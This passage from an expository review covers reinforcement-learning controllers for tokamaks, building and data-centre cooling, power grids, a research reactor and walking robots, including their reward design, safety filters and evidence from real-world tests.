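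The snowflake's X-points were off target by 3.7 centimetres on average, and some quantities settled at a constant distance from their targets. Training penalised disruptions but could not guarantee that the policy would avoid them. The team recommends a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller, for any tokamak that cannot tolerate a disruption.

### How a reward states an intention

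"Keep the plasma in this shape" has to become a number before a policy can learn from it. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe the reward term for shape, which amounts to:

$$r(x) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(x-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the distance between the actual and target boundaries. The designers choose $g$, an error they consider good, and $b$, one they consider bad. The score is 1 when $x$ is $g$ or less, and 0.1 when $x$ equals $b$. The original experiments used $g = 0.5$ and $b = 5$ centimetres. Tracey and colleagues also tried a stricter version, with $g = 0$ and $b = 2.5$ centimetres.

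| Boundary error | Original score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under the original term, a policy gains nothing by reducing its error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres. In a simulated test of holding the plasma in one simple shape, policies trained with it had an average error of 0.57 centimetres, close to the point where the score stops rising. The stricter term reduced the average error to 0.20 centimetres.

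However, a stricter reward is not always better. When the team applied one to the X-points of the snowflake from the start of training, the average error rose from 0.67 to 1.20 centimetres. Early attempts were so far off that almost all of them scored close to zero, so the algorithm could learn little about which changes would help. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one reduced the error to 0.29 centimetres.

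Designers also have to weigh goals against each other. The TCV reward combines its terms so that the worst one counts most. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulation study, a score falls to 0.1 when stored energy is off by 200 megajoules or when the safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist, is off by 2.0. The designers therefore judged that these two errors should be penalized equally, and the policy is trained on that judgement.

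The policy is free to choose anything the reward does not specify. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma round, a good solution that nobody had asked for, since a round plasma has no vertical instability. Another policy used the shaping coils to help drive the plasma current, which the central coils normally drive. The reward did not cover the resulting forces on the machine's structure, so the team added a term that kept the currents in the two central circuits close together. *AI Finds A Way* probably describes the same episode, but with a different remedy.

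A reward term can also compensate for a hardware fault that the simulator omits. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a coil current reverses direction. The team could not easily model this, so they penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to use a high voltage to cross zero quickly.

### Accuracy on the real machine

Tracey and colleagues then tested their improvements on TCV. In simulation, the stricter shape reward had cut the boundary error of an updated baseline policy from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres. On the tokamak, the stricter policy had the larger error, at 0.86 centimetres compared with 0.70 for the baseline. With only one pulse for each policy, these results are weak evidence about which is better, but they show that a gain in simulation may not carry over to the real machine.

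In the snowflake configuration, the error in the X-points fell from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres, still far above the 0.27 achieved in simulation. But vertical oscillations grew until the plasma disrupted, 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, so the 1.74 figure covers only the time before control was lost.

A network without memory cannot add up past errors as a PID controller does, so the team calculated the average error in plasma current and supplied it as an extra input. In simulation, this greatly reduced the constant offset from the target current. The team also shortened training, which is slow because the simulator takes about two seconds to simulate a tenth of a millisecond, or roughly five hours for a one-second pulse. Starting some copies of the simulator partway through the pulse cut the training time for one task from 40 hours to about 10.

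A trained policy was quite specific to its task. One that scored 98.5 out of 100 in simulation scored 97.3 when the team moved the target down two centimetres, and 33.5 when they moved it down twenty.

### Avoiding a tearing instability

Besides shaping the plasma, a controller has to prevent tearing instabilities. Magnetic field lines inside the plasma lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing instability, these lines break and reconnect, forming "islands" that let heat escape and often lead to a disruption. Conventional controllers react after an island appears, which can be too late. Simulations that calculate the risk from physics are too slow to run during a pulse.

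Seo and colleagues worked on this problem at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They first trained a network on past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", the likelihood of a tearing instability, 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then took the place of a simulator in training the policy, which makes the method a form of offline reinforcement learning. The policy observes five profiles, each giving one quantity, such as temperature or rotation, at 33 points between the plasma's centre and its edge. It sets the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape, while conventional controllers work out the individual coil currents and beams. The reward is short:

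$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\beta_N$ is the normalised pressure, $T$ the predicted tearability and $k$ a threshold that the designers choose. With $k = 0.5$ and a pressure of 2.3, a tearability of 0.49 gives a reward of 2.3, while 0.51 gives −0.01. Below the threshold, tearability does not affect the reward, so 0.01 would also give 2.3.

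The team ran policies with three thresholds. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted to the planned end of the experiment, though the 0.7 policy spent much of it close to the limit. The most cautious policy, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. The predictor gave 300 milliseconds' warning of an instability, and the policy tried to reduce beam power. It couldn't, because power was already at the minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. Training had not included this minimum.

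Under conventional control, a plasma at a pressure of 2.3 had developed a tearing instability and disrupted. Before the learned policy took over, all but one of the session's plasmas disrupted. Afterwards two did, one of them following an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. This result is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. Seo and colleagues also report that tearability stayed below 0.5 in their main experiment, but the plasma's survival is better evidence because they calculated tearability with the same predictor they had used to train the policy.

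### PACMAN

Most early learned controllers were one-off demonstrations. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a shared framework for them called PACMAN, short for Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning. It has four stages:

1. The input stage collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors.
2. The model stage runs networks that estimate or predict the plasma's state. Reinforcement-learning policies also run here.
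3. The controller stage turns the results into commands for equipment such as heating beams and gas valves.
4. The output stage checks the commands, applies limits and passes them on to DIII-D's conventional control system.

The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced PACMAN in September 2026. Rothstein says in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) that one cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. That is far too slow for the vertical drifts that the TCV policy corrects, and Rothstein and colleagues call PACMAN inappropriate for them. It suits slower problems, and the team has used it in five experiments.

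| Task | What the learned part does | What sets the final command |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and heat retention | Chooses beam and microwave power | The RL policy, within fixed limits |
| Tearing avoidance | Predicts the probability of tearing | Fixed probability thresholds |
| Bursts from the plasma's edge | Predicts the next burst | A separate controller outside PACMAN |
| Waves driven by fast particles | Detects the waves | A proportional rule for beam power |
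| Density and rotation profiles | Simplifies the measured profiles | An optimiser that calculates the best settings |

Only the first of these uses reinforcement learning to choose the commands. One network selects one of three policies based on the plasma's internal heat barrier, a region that holds heat in unusually well. The selected policy sets the power of the microwaves, the beams aimed at the centre and the beams aimed away from it. It had "complete control of the heating systems", according to the announcement, but hard-coded limits applied.

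In the tearing experiment, a network predicts the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, and a fixed rule determines the response. When the predicted probability passes 10 percent, the rule redirects one microwave source to the place where tearing would start, and at 20 percent it redirects a second. Physicists can read and change these thresholds, but they still cannot tell why the network gives a particular probability.

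The output stage clamps beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and some coil currents to set ranges. This protects equipment from extreme commands, but a permitted beam power can still destabilise the plasma. If two controllers send conflicting commands for the same equipment, the output stage sends neither and alerts the operators. A controller also issues no command when an essential measurement is missing. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown instead.

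### Learning from old experiments

Physics simulators predict a plasma's shape well but its internal profiles much less reliably. Several groups therefore train policies on archived data from the DIII-D tokamak. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) includes an experiment on the machine itself.

Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, use data from about 16,000 past pulses to address two weaknesses of this approach. First, archived profiles are smooth because analysts reconstruct them afterwards, whereas a policy receives rough estimates during the pulse. The team trained a converter that turns archived profiles into realistic live ones, so that the policy could train on the kind of data it will receive. Second, two plasmas can look identical at one moment and then develop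 differently, so the team also gave the policy a summary of recent history, taken from the memory of a network that predicts the plasma. Tracking improved substantially in simulation, but the team claims only that its tests on DIII-D show the method is feasible.

Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, built RL4F, a benchmark for comparing such methods. They trained 25 networks on roughly 18,000 DIII-D pulses to simulate the tokamak, then used them to generate 5,882 artificial pulses. Each method learns from the artificial pulses and then has to steer the simulated tokamak towards target profiles. The first version of the benchmark had four tasks. 机器之心 reported in December 2026 that the current version has six and that the NeurIPS conference has accepted the work.

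Methods that learn their own model of the plasma came first on all six tasks, but no single method was best at all of them. RAMBO controlled rotation best, but its error on temperature was 3.4 times the lowest. Two of the reinforcement-learning methods did worse on rotation than imitating past operators.

RL4F makes comparisons easy and repeatable, but it tests policies on neural networks that simulate the tokamak, and a policy could score well by exploiting the networks' mistakes. The highest-scoring methods may also have an advantage, because they learn their models with the same network design that the benchmark uses for its simulator. All the data come from the DIII-D tokamak, so a high score is little evidence of how a policy would perform on any other.

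### Preparing for SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts meant to get more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a three-part partnership with the company. The first part is TORAX, a fast simulator of heat, current and matter in the plasma's core. In the second, search programs, some using reinforcement learning, use TORAX to look for good operating plans. In the third, the partners are studying whether a learned policy could sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot.

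SPARC had not been switched on at that point, so all of this was preparation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* says AI could become one component of the control system. It also says Google has invested in the company and agreed to buy power from its first plant, which gives both partners a reason for optimism. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still presented net energy as a future achievement in August 2026. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October on plans for a digital copy of SPARC that will learn from every pulse.

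The TCV results are a reason to try reinforcement learning on SPARC, but they don't show how well it will work there. Degrave and colleagues were confident that their method would apply, with a few modifications, to other tokamaks that meet certain technical requirements, but they tested it only on TCV.

### What physicists can explain

Physicists can explain much about what these policies achieve. They know the equations for the magnetic forces, wrote the reward, and can reconstruct the plasma's shape after each pulse. They can also explain why an unexpected solution works, such as the round plasma on TCV.

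For a tearing-avoidance policy, Seo and colleagues plotted the predicted tearability for every possible beam power at each moment of a pulse, alongside the power the policy chose. The plot shows that the policy was keeping the prediction below its threshold. It doesn't show why the predictor, a neural network that the team calls a "black box", expected tearing.

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) examined a neural network that predicts tearing, using Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The predicted risk rose exponentially with ion temperature at the plasma's core, but only linearly with electron temperature. This suggests that plasmas with relatively hot electrons may be more stable, which physicists can test by experiment. The analysis covered one type of plasma and describes what the network learned from past data, which may differ from what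 causes tearing.

The policy on TCV is harder to explain than a conventional controller, which reconstructs the plasma's shape as an intermediate step. If conventional control fails, engineers can compare that reconstruction with a more careful one to find out whether the controller's estimate of the shape was wrong or it responded badly to a correct estimate. Degrave and colleagues' network maps measurements to voltages without producing an estimate of the shape, so engineers cannot make this comparison.

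This limited what Tracey and colleagues could conclude when their stricter policy did worse on the tokamak than in simulation. They noticed that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and suggested that the policy performed poorly at that resistivity. They could check this by raising the resistivity in the simulator. If the error grew, they would know a condition under which the policy fails, but not how the network turns those 92 measurements into the wrong voltages.

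## Cooling plants and power grids

The learned policy on the TCV tokamak replaced the feedback loops and commanded the coils directly. In a cooling plant, a learned policy can instead choose only the setpoints, such as a target water temperature, while conventional controllers run the equipment to reach them. Temperatures in a building change over minutes, so updating the setpoints every five minutes is usually enough. If the policy fails, the conventional controllers keep working.

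BCOOLER, the controller for commercial buildings, is unusually well documented. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe its design, its live tests and many of the problems they encountered.

### How BCOOLER chooses its targets

A chiller plant moves heat out of a building in two steps. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, take heat from the water that cools the indoor air and pass it to a second loop of water. Cooling towers then release that heat outdoors, mainly by evaporation. Running the towers harder uses more power but reduces the power the chillers need, so the balance that uses the least power overall depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs. Trane, which supplied the control systems, normally ran the plants with fixed rules for when to switch equipment on and which setpoints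 to use.

BCOOLER uses 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and sets 12 quantities, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. The team specified 59 limits on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings. BCOOLER can obey the limits on actions exactly, for example by never proposing a chiller setpoint above 52 degrees Fahrenheit. Sensor readings depend on how the plant responds, so BCOOLER has to predict whether they will stay within their limits.

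An ensemble of ten neural networks makes these predictions. All ten have the same design and train on the same data, but they start from different random parameters and receive the data in a different order. Each network predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER keeps an action only if, for every limited reading,

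$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions for action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that sets how cautious the controller is. (For a lower limit, the signs are reversed.) At each step the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the action limits and discards those that fail this test. It then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the energy predictions.

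Suppose a temperature must not exceed 27 degrees, and the controller has three options. The numbers are illustrative, and the energy figures already include the penalty for disagreement.

| Option | Energy | Predicted temperature | Spread | Tested value, multiplier 2 | Tested value, multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 26.0 | 0.6 | 27.2, rejected | 26.6, chosen |
| B | 85 | 25.8 | 0.4 | 26.6, chosen | 26.2, allowed |
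| C | 95 | 24.0 | 0.3 | 24.6, allowed | 24.3, allowed |

With a multiplier of 2, the controller rejects A even though its predicted temperature is one degree below the limit, and choosing B instead uses 5 more units of energy. With a multiplier of 1, the value BCOOLER used, the controller chooses A. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the spread as its standard deviation, A would exceed the limit about 5 percent of the time and B about 0.1 percent.

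Real errors may not follow that curve. The ten networks are trained on the same data and can all make the same mistake, so the spread can be small even when the prediction is wrong. Luo and colleagues claim only that the controller respects the limits on sensor readings if its predictions are correct, which is much weaker than a formal guarantee.

BCOOLER explores one time in twenty by choosing at random among the actions that passed the filter. It still favours actions with low predicted energy use, but when exploring it also favours those the networks disagree about, because data from such actions is the most useful for training the networks.

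### When the log contains too little variety

The team started with less than a year of records from Trane's rules. Because the rules were fixed, many of the settings hardly ever changed. A network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the building's load alone, and the early networks often ignored the actions completely, which made them useless for choosing between actions. Their average error didn't reveal the problem because the settings hardly changed in the test records either. The filter doesn't protect against this either, since ten networks can all ignore the same setting and make similar predictions.

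The team found the fault by taking a recorded situation, altering one action, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. When a building needs little cooling, for example, running two chillers uses more electricity than running one, but the early networks predicted no difference. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, and the average score on them became the main criterion for deploying a new network. An engineer can run such a test without knowing how the network computes its answer.

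To improve the scores, the team limited each part of the network to the measurements and actions relevant to its prediction, even though this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. To fix this, the team discarded the old records, which were roughly ten times as numerous as BCOOLER's own, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's time in control. Those data accumulated slowly, at about 300 records a day, but covered a much wider range of actions.

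BCOOLER is therefore only partly a case of offline reinforcement learning, because it learns from actions that it tried on the building itself.

The team wrote rules by hand to choose how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the networks. They did this because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, while the networks cover only the next 15 minutes.

### Nine and thirteen percent

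Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER on a university campus and in the mixed-use building that contained the clinic. Each test lasted about three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and patterns of use. They excluded the two hours after each handover, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's decisions, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads.

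BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned those rules before the tests, so the savings over a typical plant might have been larger. BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves less to optimise.

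The alternating design makes this good evidence that the whole system saved energy at these two sites, but it can't show which part of the system was responsible. Savings increased during one of the tests, but the team was also fixing software, the networks were gaining data, and autumn was arriving. Testing one system design against another would have taken too long. The tests also ran between seasons, so they provide little evidence about performance over a full summer.

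The team could explain some of what BCOOLER had learned. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder than Trane's rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers. It also compensated for a faulty sensor. In one case, the supply water had to be 45 degrees Fahrenheit or colder, and one chiller's thermometer read two degrees higher than the main one. BCOOLER set that chiller to 47 degrees, which produced water at exactly 45.

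That correction saves energy only while the fault remains. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setpoint would produce water two degrees over the limit until the networks adapted to the change. Luo and colleagues observed sudden jumps in readings after recalibration, and cite such changes as a reason the controller must adapt quickly.

Trane's rules remained the default throughout. BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch, and the building's own control system could check and modify BCOOLER's settings before they reached the equipment. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. BCOOLER found no permitted action several times, usually because some limits contradicted each other. Facility managers had never needed to state their requirements so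 precisely, and the team worked with Trane to relax limits that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Cooling data centres

Data centres are an attractive target for deep reinforcement learning because cooling accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the energy a large one uses. But experimenting on them is risky, since overheating can interrupt the services they host.

Meta avoids experimenting on live servers by training its cooling policy in a physics-based simulator. Many of its data centres draw in outside air, and the policy sets only the airflow target for the supply fans. Meta starts from recorded conditions, tries different airflows in the simulator, and updates the policy with the actions that scored best. Engineers can also simulate weather and loads that a site has never had. In a pilot that began in 2021 in one region, the policy reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20 percent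 on average and water use by 4 percent, while temperatures stayed within specification. By August 2026 Meta had extended the method to its air-cooled data centres generally, but the savings it reports still come from the pilot. Most of its newest sites for AI use liquid cooling instead.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two server rooms in a Chinese data centre using only 15 to 20 months of data from conventional control, with no simulator and no exploration. The policies set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit directly, whereas BCOOLER adjusts targets for another controller.

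These records have the same lack of variety, so value estimates for unrecorded actions are again unreliable. Zhan and colleagues therefore train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lVert \pi(s)-a \rVert^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

The first term rewards actions with a high estimated value. The second penalises distance from $a$, the action that the conventional controller took in the recorded situation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two terms. The third term uses the fact that basic physical laws also hold if time runs backwards. One network predicts how the room will change and another predicts the same change in reverse. If their predictions for an action are inconsistent, $\ell_{\text{sym}}$ is large and the policy learns to avoid that action.

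The temperature limit is built into the reward as a penalty that grows when the air supplied to the servers approaches or exceeds 25 degrees Celsius. This protects the servers less strongly than BCOOLER's filter, because a policy can in principle incur the penalty in exchange for a large enough energy saving. On a test rig with 22 servers, two other reinforcement-learning methods saved energy by exceeding the temperature limit. The team's policy stayed within it, both on the rig and during about 2,000 hours in the data centre.

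The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter of the power of one fan at full speed while moving roughly the same amount of air. This helps explain why the savings grew as operators let the policy control more units, from 4 at first to 6 and finally all 10 or 11 in a room.

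Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent, measured as the reduction in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. The highest figure compares a 24-hour run of the policy in November with a few hours of conventional control in May. In a better comparison, the team ran the policy on four units for two weeks in June and conventional control for the next two weeks, and the policy did better at every server load. The figures exclude the chillers that supply the cold water, although the team found no noticeable effect on the water system in two short checks. In the room with the largest saving, the ratio fell from 4.32 to 3.40 percent, so the policy saved electricity equal to a little under 1 percent of what the servers used.

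### Google's system and the dispute over its name

Google reported the largest saving. In 2016 it introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Operators learned from it, for instance that spreading the load over more equipment saves energy, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a successor that applies its settings directly. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions will affect energy use, and the system picks the best action that meets its safety constraints.

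The announcement mentions eight safeguards. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' list of limits. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen settings against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant's ordinary rules then take over. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment allowed, giving up some of the possible savings.

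Over nine months, the data centres' cooling efficiency went from 12 percent to around 30 percent better than before AI control. Because days with and without AI control were not alternated, changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the difference, so this is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's 9 and 13 percent.

Rawat does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it is not predictive control. In predictive control, a model forecasts the effect of each possible action, and an optimiser picks the action with the best forecast. The 2018 announcement fits that description and never mentions reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues describe a separate Google method for cooling server rooms as predictive control with a simple linear model. Yet Meta's account of its own pilot lists that method among reinforcement-learning approaches,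 so Rawat's caution is reasonable.

However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that BCOOLER's core reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. BCOOLER also works by forecasting the effects of actions and picking the best action. It counts as reinforcement learning because its forecasts cover what happens as the policy continues to act, and because it learns from the results of its own choices. Google's system probably qualifies too, but the announcement doesn't explain what its networks learned to predict. The label makes little difference to an operator, since the settings come from neural networks' predictions in either case.

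| System | Source of training data | What it sets | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | Its own operation, after an initial period on old records | Setpoints and on-off switches | 9 and 13 percent of chiller-plant energy | Fixed rules on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues' policy | Records of conventional control | Fan speeds and valves | 14 to 21 percent of air-cooling energy, relative to server energy | Conventional control in other periods |
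| Meta's policy | A simulator, starting from recorded conditions | The airflow setpoint | 20 percent of fan energy, 4 percent of water | The usual airflow setpoint |
| Google's 2018 system | Operating data | Cooling settings | Around 30 percent in cooling efficiency | Past performance |

### Power grids

A mistake on a transmission grid can spread much further than one in a cooling plant. The grid carries electricity at high voltage over long distances, and operators can't simply send power down a chosen line, because the current divides among all available paths. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a flow of 240 megawatts, or 80 each. If a storm disconnects one, the other two carry 120 each. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, and protective equipment eventually disconnects them, which can start a blackout. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that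 it can survive the loss of any single component. Here, that means keeping the total flow to 200 megawatts or less.

One cheap way to relieve an overloaded line is to change the connections inside a substation, which redirects nearby power flows. Choosing a change is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with ten connections and two conductors to attach them to can be arranged in 512 distinct ways, and two such substations have more than 260,000 combinations.

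RTE, the French transmission operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether reinforcement learning could handle this problem. Competitors' programs operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps and must prevent a blackout while demand and generation vary. One of the 2020 contests added an opponent that disconnected lines. Strong entries rarely relied on a neural network alone. Typically, the program did nothing while all lines were well below their limits. When a line approached its limit, a neural network proposed a short list of switching actions, and the program simulated each one before choosing. This check resembles BCOOLER's filter, but it uses the physics of the grid instead of another learned prediction. It would be less reliable on a real grid, because measurements contain errors and demand can differ from the forecast.

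The new tools in control rooms give operators advice. TenneT, which operates the Dutch grid and part of the German one, developed GridOptions, a tool that proposes ways to relieve congestion expected the next day. Operators choose which to use. In 2025 California's grid operator planned a pilot of Genie, software that uses a language model to analyse reports of equipment outages, which is a different task from controlling power flows. RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project running through 2025 and 2026 on how AI can support the people who operate grids, railways and air traffic.

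There are good reasons not to give a learned policy direct control of a power grid. BCOOLER could explore because a poor setting only wasted some electricity or made a building less comfortable, whereas a poor switching action could cut power to a region, including its hospitals. The events that matter most, such as several failures during a storm, are also rare in operating records, so a policy has to learn about them from a simulator. Operators often have minutes or longer to deal with congestion, which leaves time for a person to approve each action. Automatic protection already handles faults that need a response within a fraction of a second.

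This last argument could weaken because wind and solar power make flows more variable, which gives operators more decisions to make. Google's operators asked for automatic control because carrying out recommendations by hand had become too much work, and grid operators could reach the same point. However, a data centre's operators could return to its old rules whenever they chose, whereas a grid that has blacked out has to be restarted piece by piece.

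### A research reactor

Researchers have also tried learned control on nuclear fission reactors. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) dates work on neural networks for reactor control to at least the 1990s. More recent studies applied reinforcement learning to very small reactors and to load-following, in which a reactor changes its output to match demand. Several reported that the learned controllers followed changes in power better than PID controllers with fixed settings.

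Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a reinforcement-learning model helped control PUR1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then added the model to make the loop more autonomous. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, which smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at the reactor moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems operated separately and could always override the control loop.

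The test shows that a learned model can make small adjustments to a working reactor under those conditions. The announcement doesn't include the length of time the model was in control or how closely it kept the power to its target, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. A power station would be much harder to control, because it produces far more heat and its output has to change by much more than the small fluctuations in this test.

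## Robots and self-driving vehicles

A walking robot must choose its next movement many times a second, often on unfamiliar ground and with people nearby. Researchers have trained policies to do this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics makes for industrial inspection. One such policy sets a target angle for each of the robot's 12 joints 50 times a second, and conventional controllers drive the motors towards those angles. This resembles the way BCOOLER chose setpoints, but a robot whose controller fails in mid-stride is likely to fall, whereas a chiller plant can return to its old rules at any time.

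### Learning to walk in a simulator

A policy that is learning to walk constantly falls over, which can break a real robot, so developers train nearly all walking policies in simulators. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. Each copy took 24 actions, about half a second of walking, between updates to the policy. The team made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes, during which the copies accumulated about 34 days of simulated experience.

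The reward has nine terms. The most important one compares the robot's horizontal velocity with the velocity that the operator has commanded:

$$r = e^{-\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v \rVert^2 / 0.25}$$

An error of 0.1 metres per second scores 0.96, and an error of 0.5 scores 0.37. Other terms penalise high motor torques, jerky movements and knocks to the knees or shins. One term rewards longer steps, mainly because they look better. No term specifies a gait, but the policy always learned to trot. It also tended to learn odd movements, such as dragging a leg, until the team adjusted the weights of the terms.

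The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters directly. During training the policy outputs a bell curve for each joint, and the robot tries an angle drawn at random from it. A value function predicts the return, and the difference between the return the robot actually gets and this prediction is the advantage, $A$. The basic update moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

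$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

This makes actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted, and less likely if they turned out worse. If bending a knee further than usual got a copy over a step, the centre of the bell curve moves towards the larger bend in similar situations. A single result may be luck, so each update averages over 98,304 samples. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 percent in one update, because samples from the old policy are poor evidence about a very different one.

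Each copy of the robot starts on easy ground. It moves to a harder patch if it crosses its current one, and back to an easier patch if it covers less than half the expected distance. On patches with stairs, the steps get higher with difficulty, from 5 to 20 centimetres.

Simulating thousands of robots at once lets engineers retrain a policy quickly after correcting the simulator, although it does not make the simulator itself more accurate. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find a mismatch with the simulation, correct the simulator and train again. The team, at Amazon, cut the training step for a humanoid, a robot with a human-like body, to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. But the cycle corrects only mismatches that have caused trouble in a test.

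### Randomising the physics

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list dozens of possible mismatches between a simulator and a real robot, including limbs that bend under load, motors that respond late, gears that wear, and batteries whose voltage drops during hard acceleration, which leaves the motors weaker than they were in the simulator. They also warn that a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors can endanger anyone near the real robot.

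Engineers can reduce some of these errors directly. ANYmal's motors contain springs that are hard to model, so Rudin and colleagues used a small neural network to calculate the torque each command would produce. They followed earlier work that trained such a network on measurements from the real motors.

To deal with the errors that remain, developers use domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed each robot every ten seconds. Developers of humanoids often go further. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) varies friction from 0.1, about as slippery as ice, to 3.0, stickier than almost any floor. It also changes the mass of the robot's body by −5 to +10 kilograms and delays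 its actions by 10 to 50 milliseconds. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses somewhat narrower ranges, and its policies ran on the real robot without further training.

Randomisation works because the policy can't rely on any one version of the physics. If every action took effect after exactly 20 milliseconds, a policy could learn to time its footfalls to that delay. If the delay varies, it has to learn movements that work at any delay in the range. The real robot is then one more variation, if its properties fall within the randomised ranges.

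A policy trained to walk on both ice and concrete may step more cautiously than it needs to on concrete. Randomising over wide ranges also slows learning. And engineers can vary only what the simulator models, so randomising friction doesn't prepare a policy for a worn gearbox, except by making it more tolerant of disturbances in general.

### A teacher with more information

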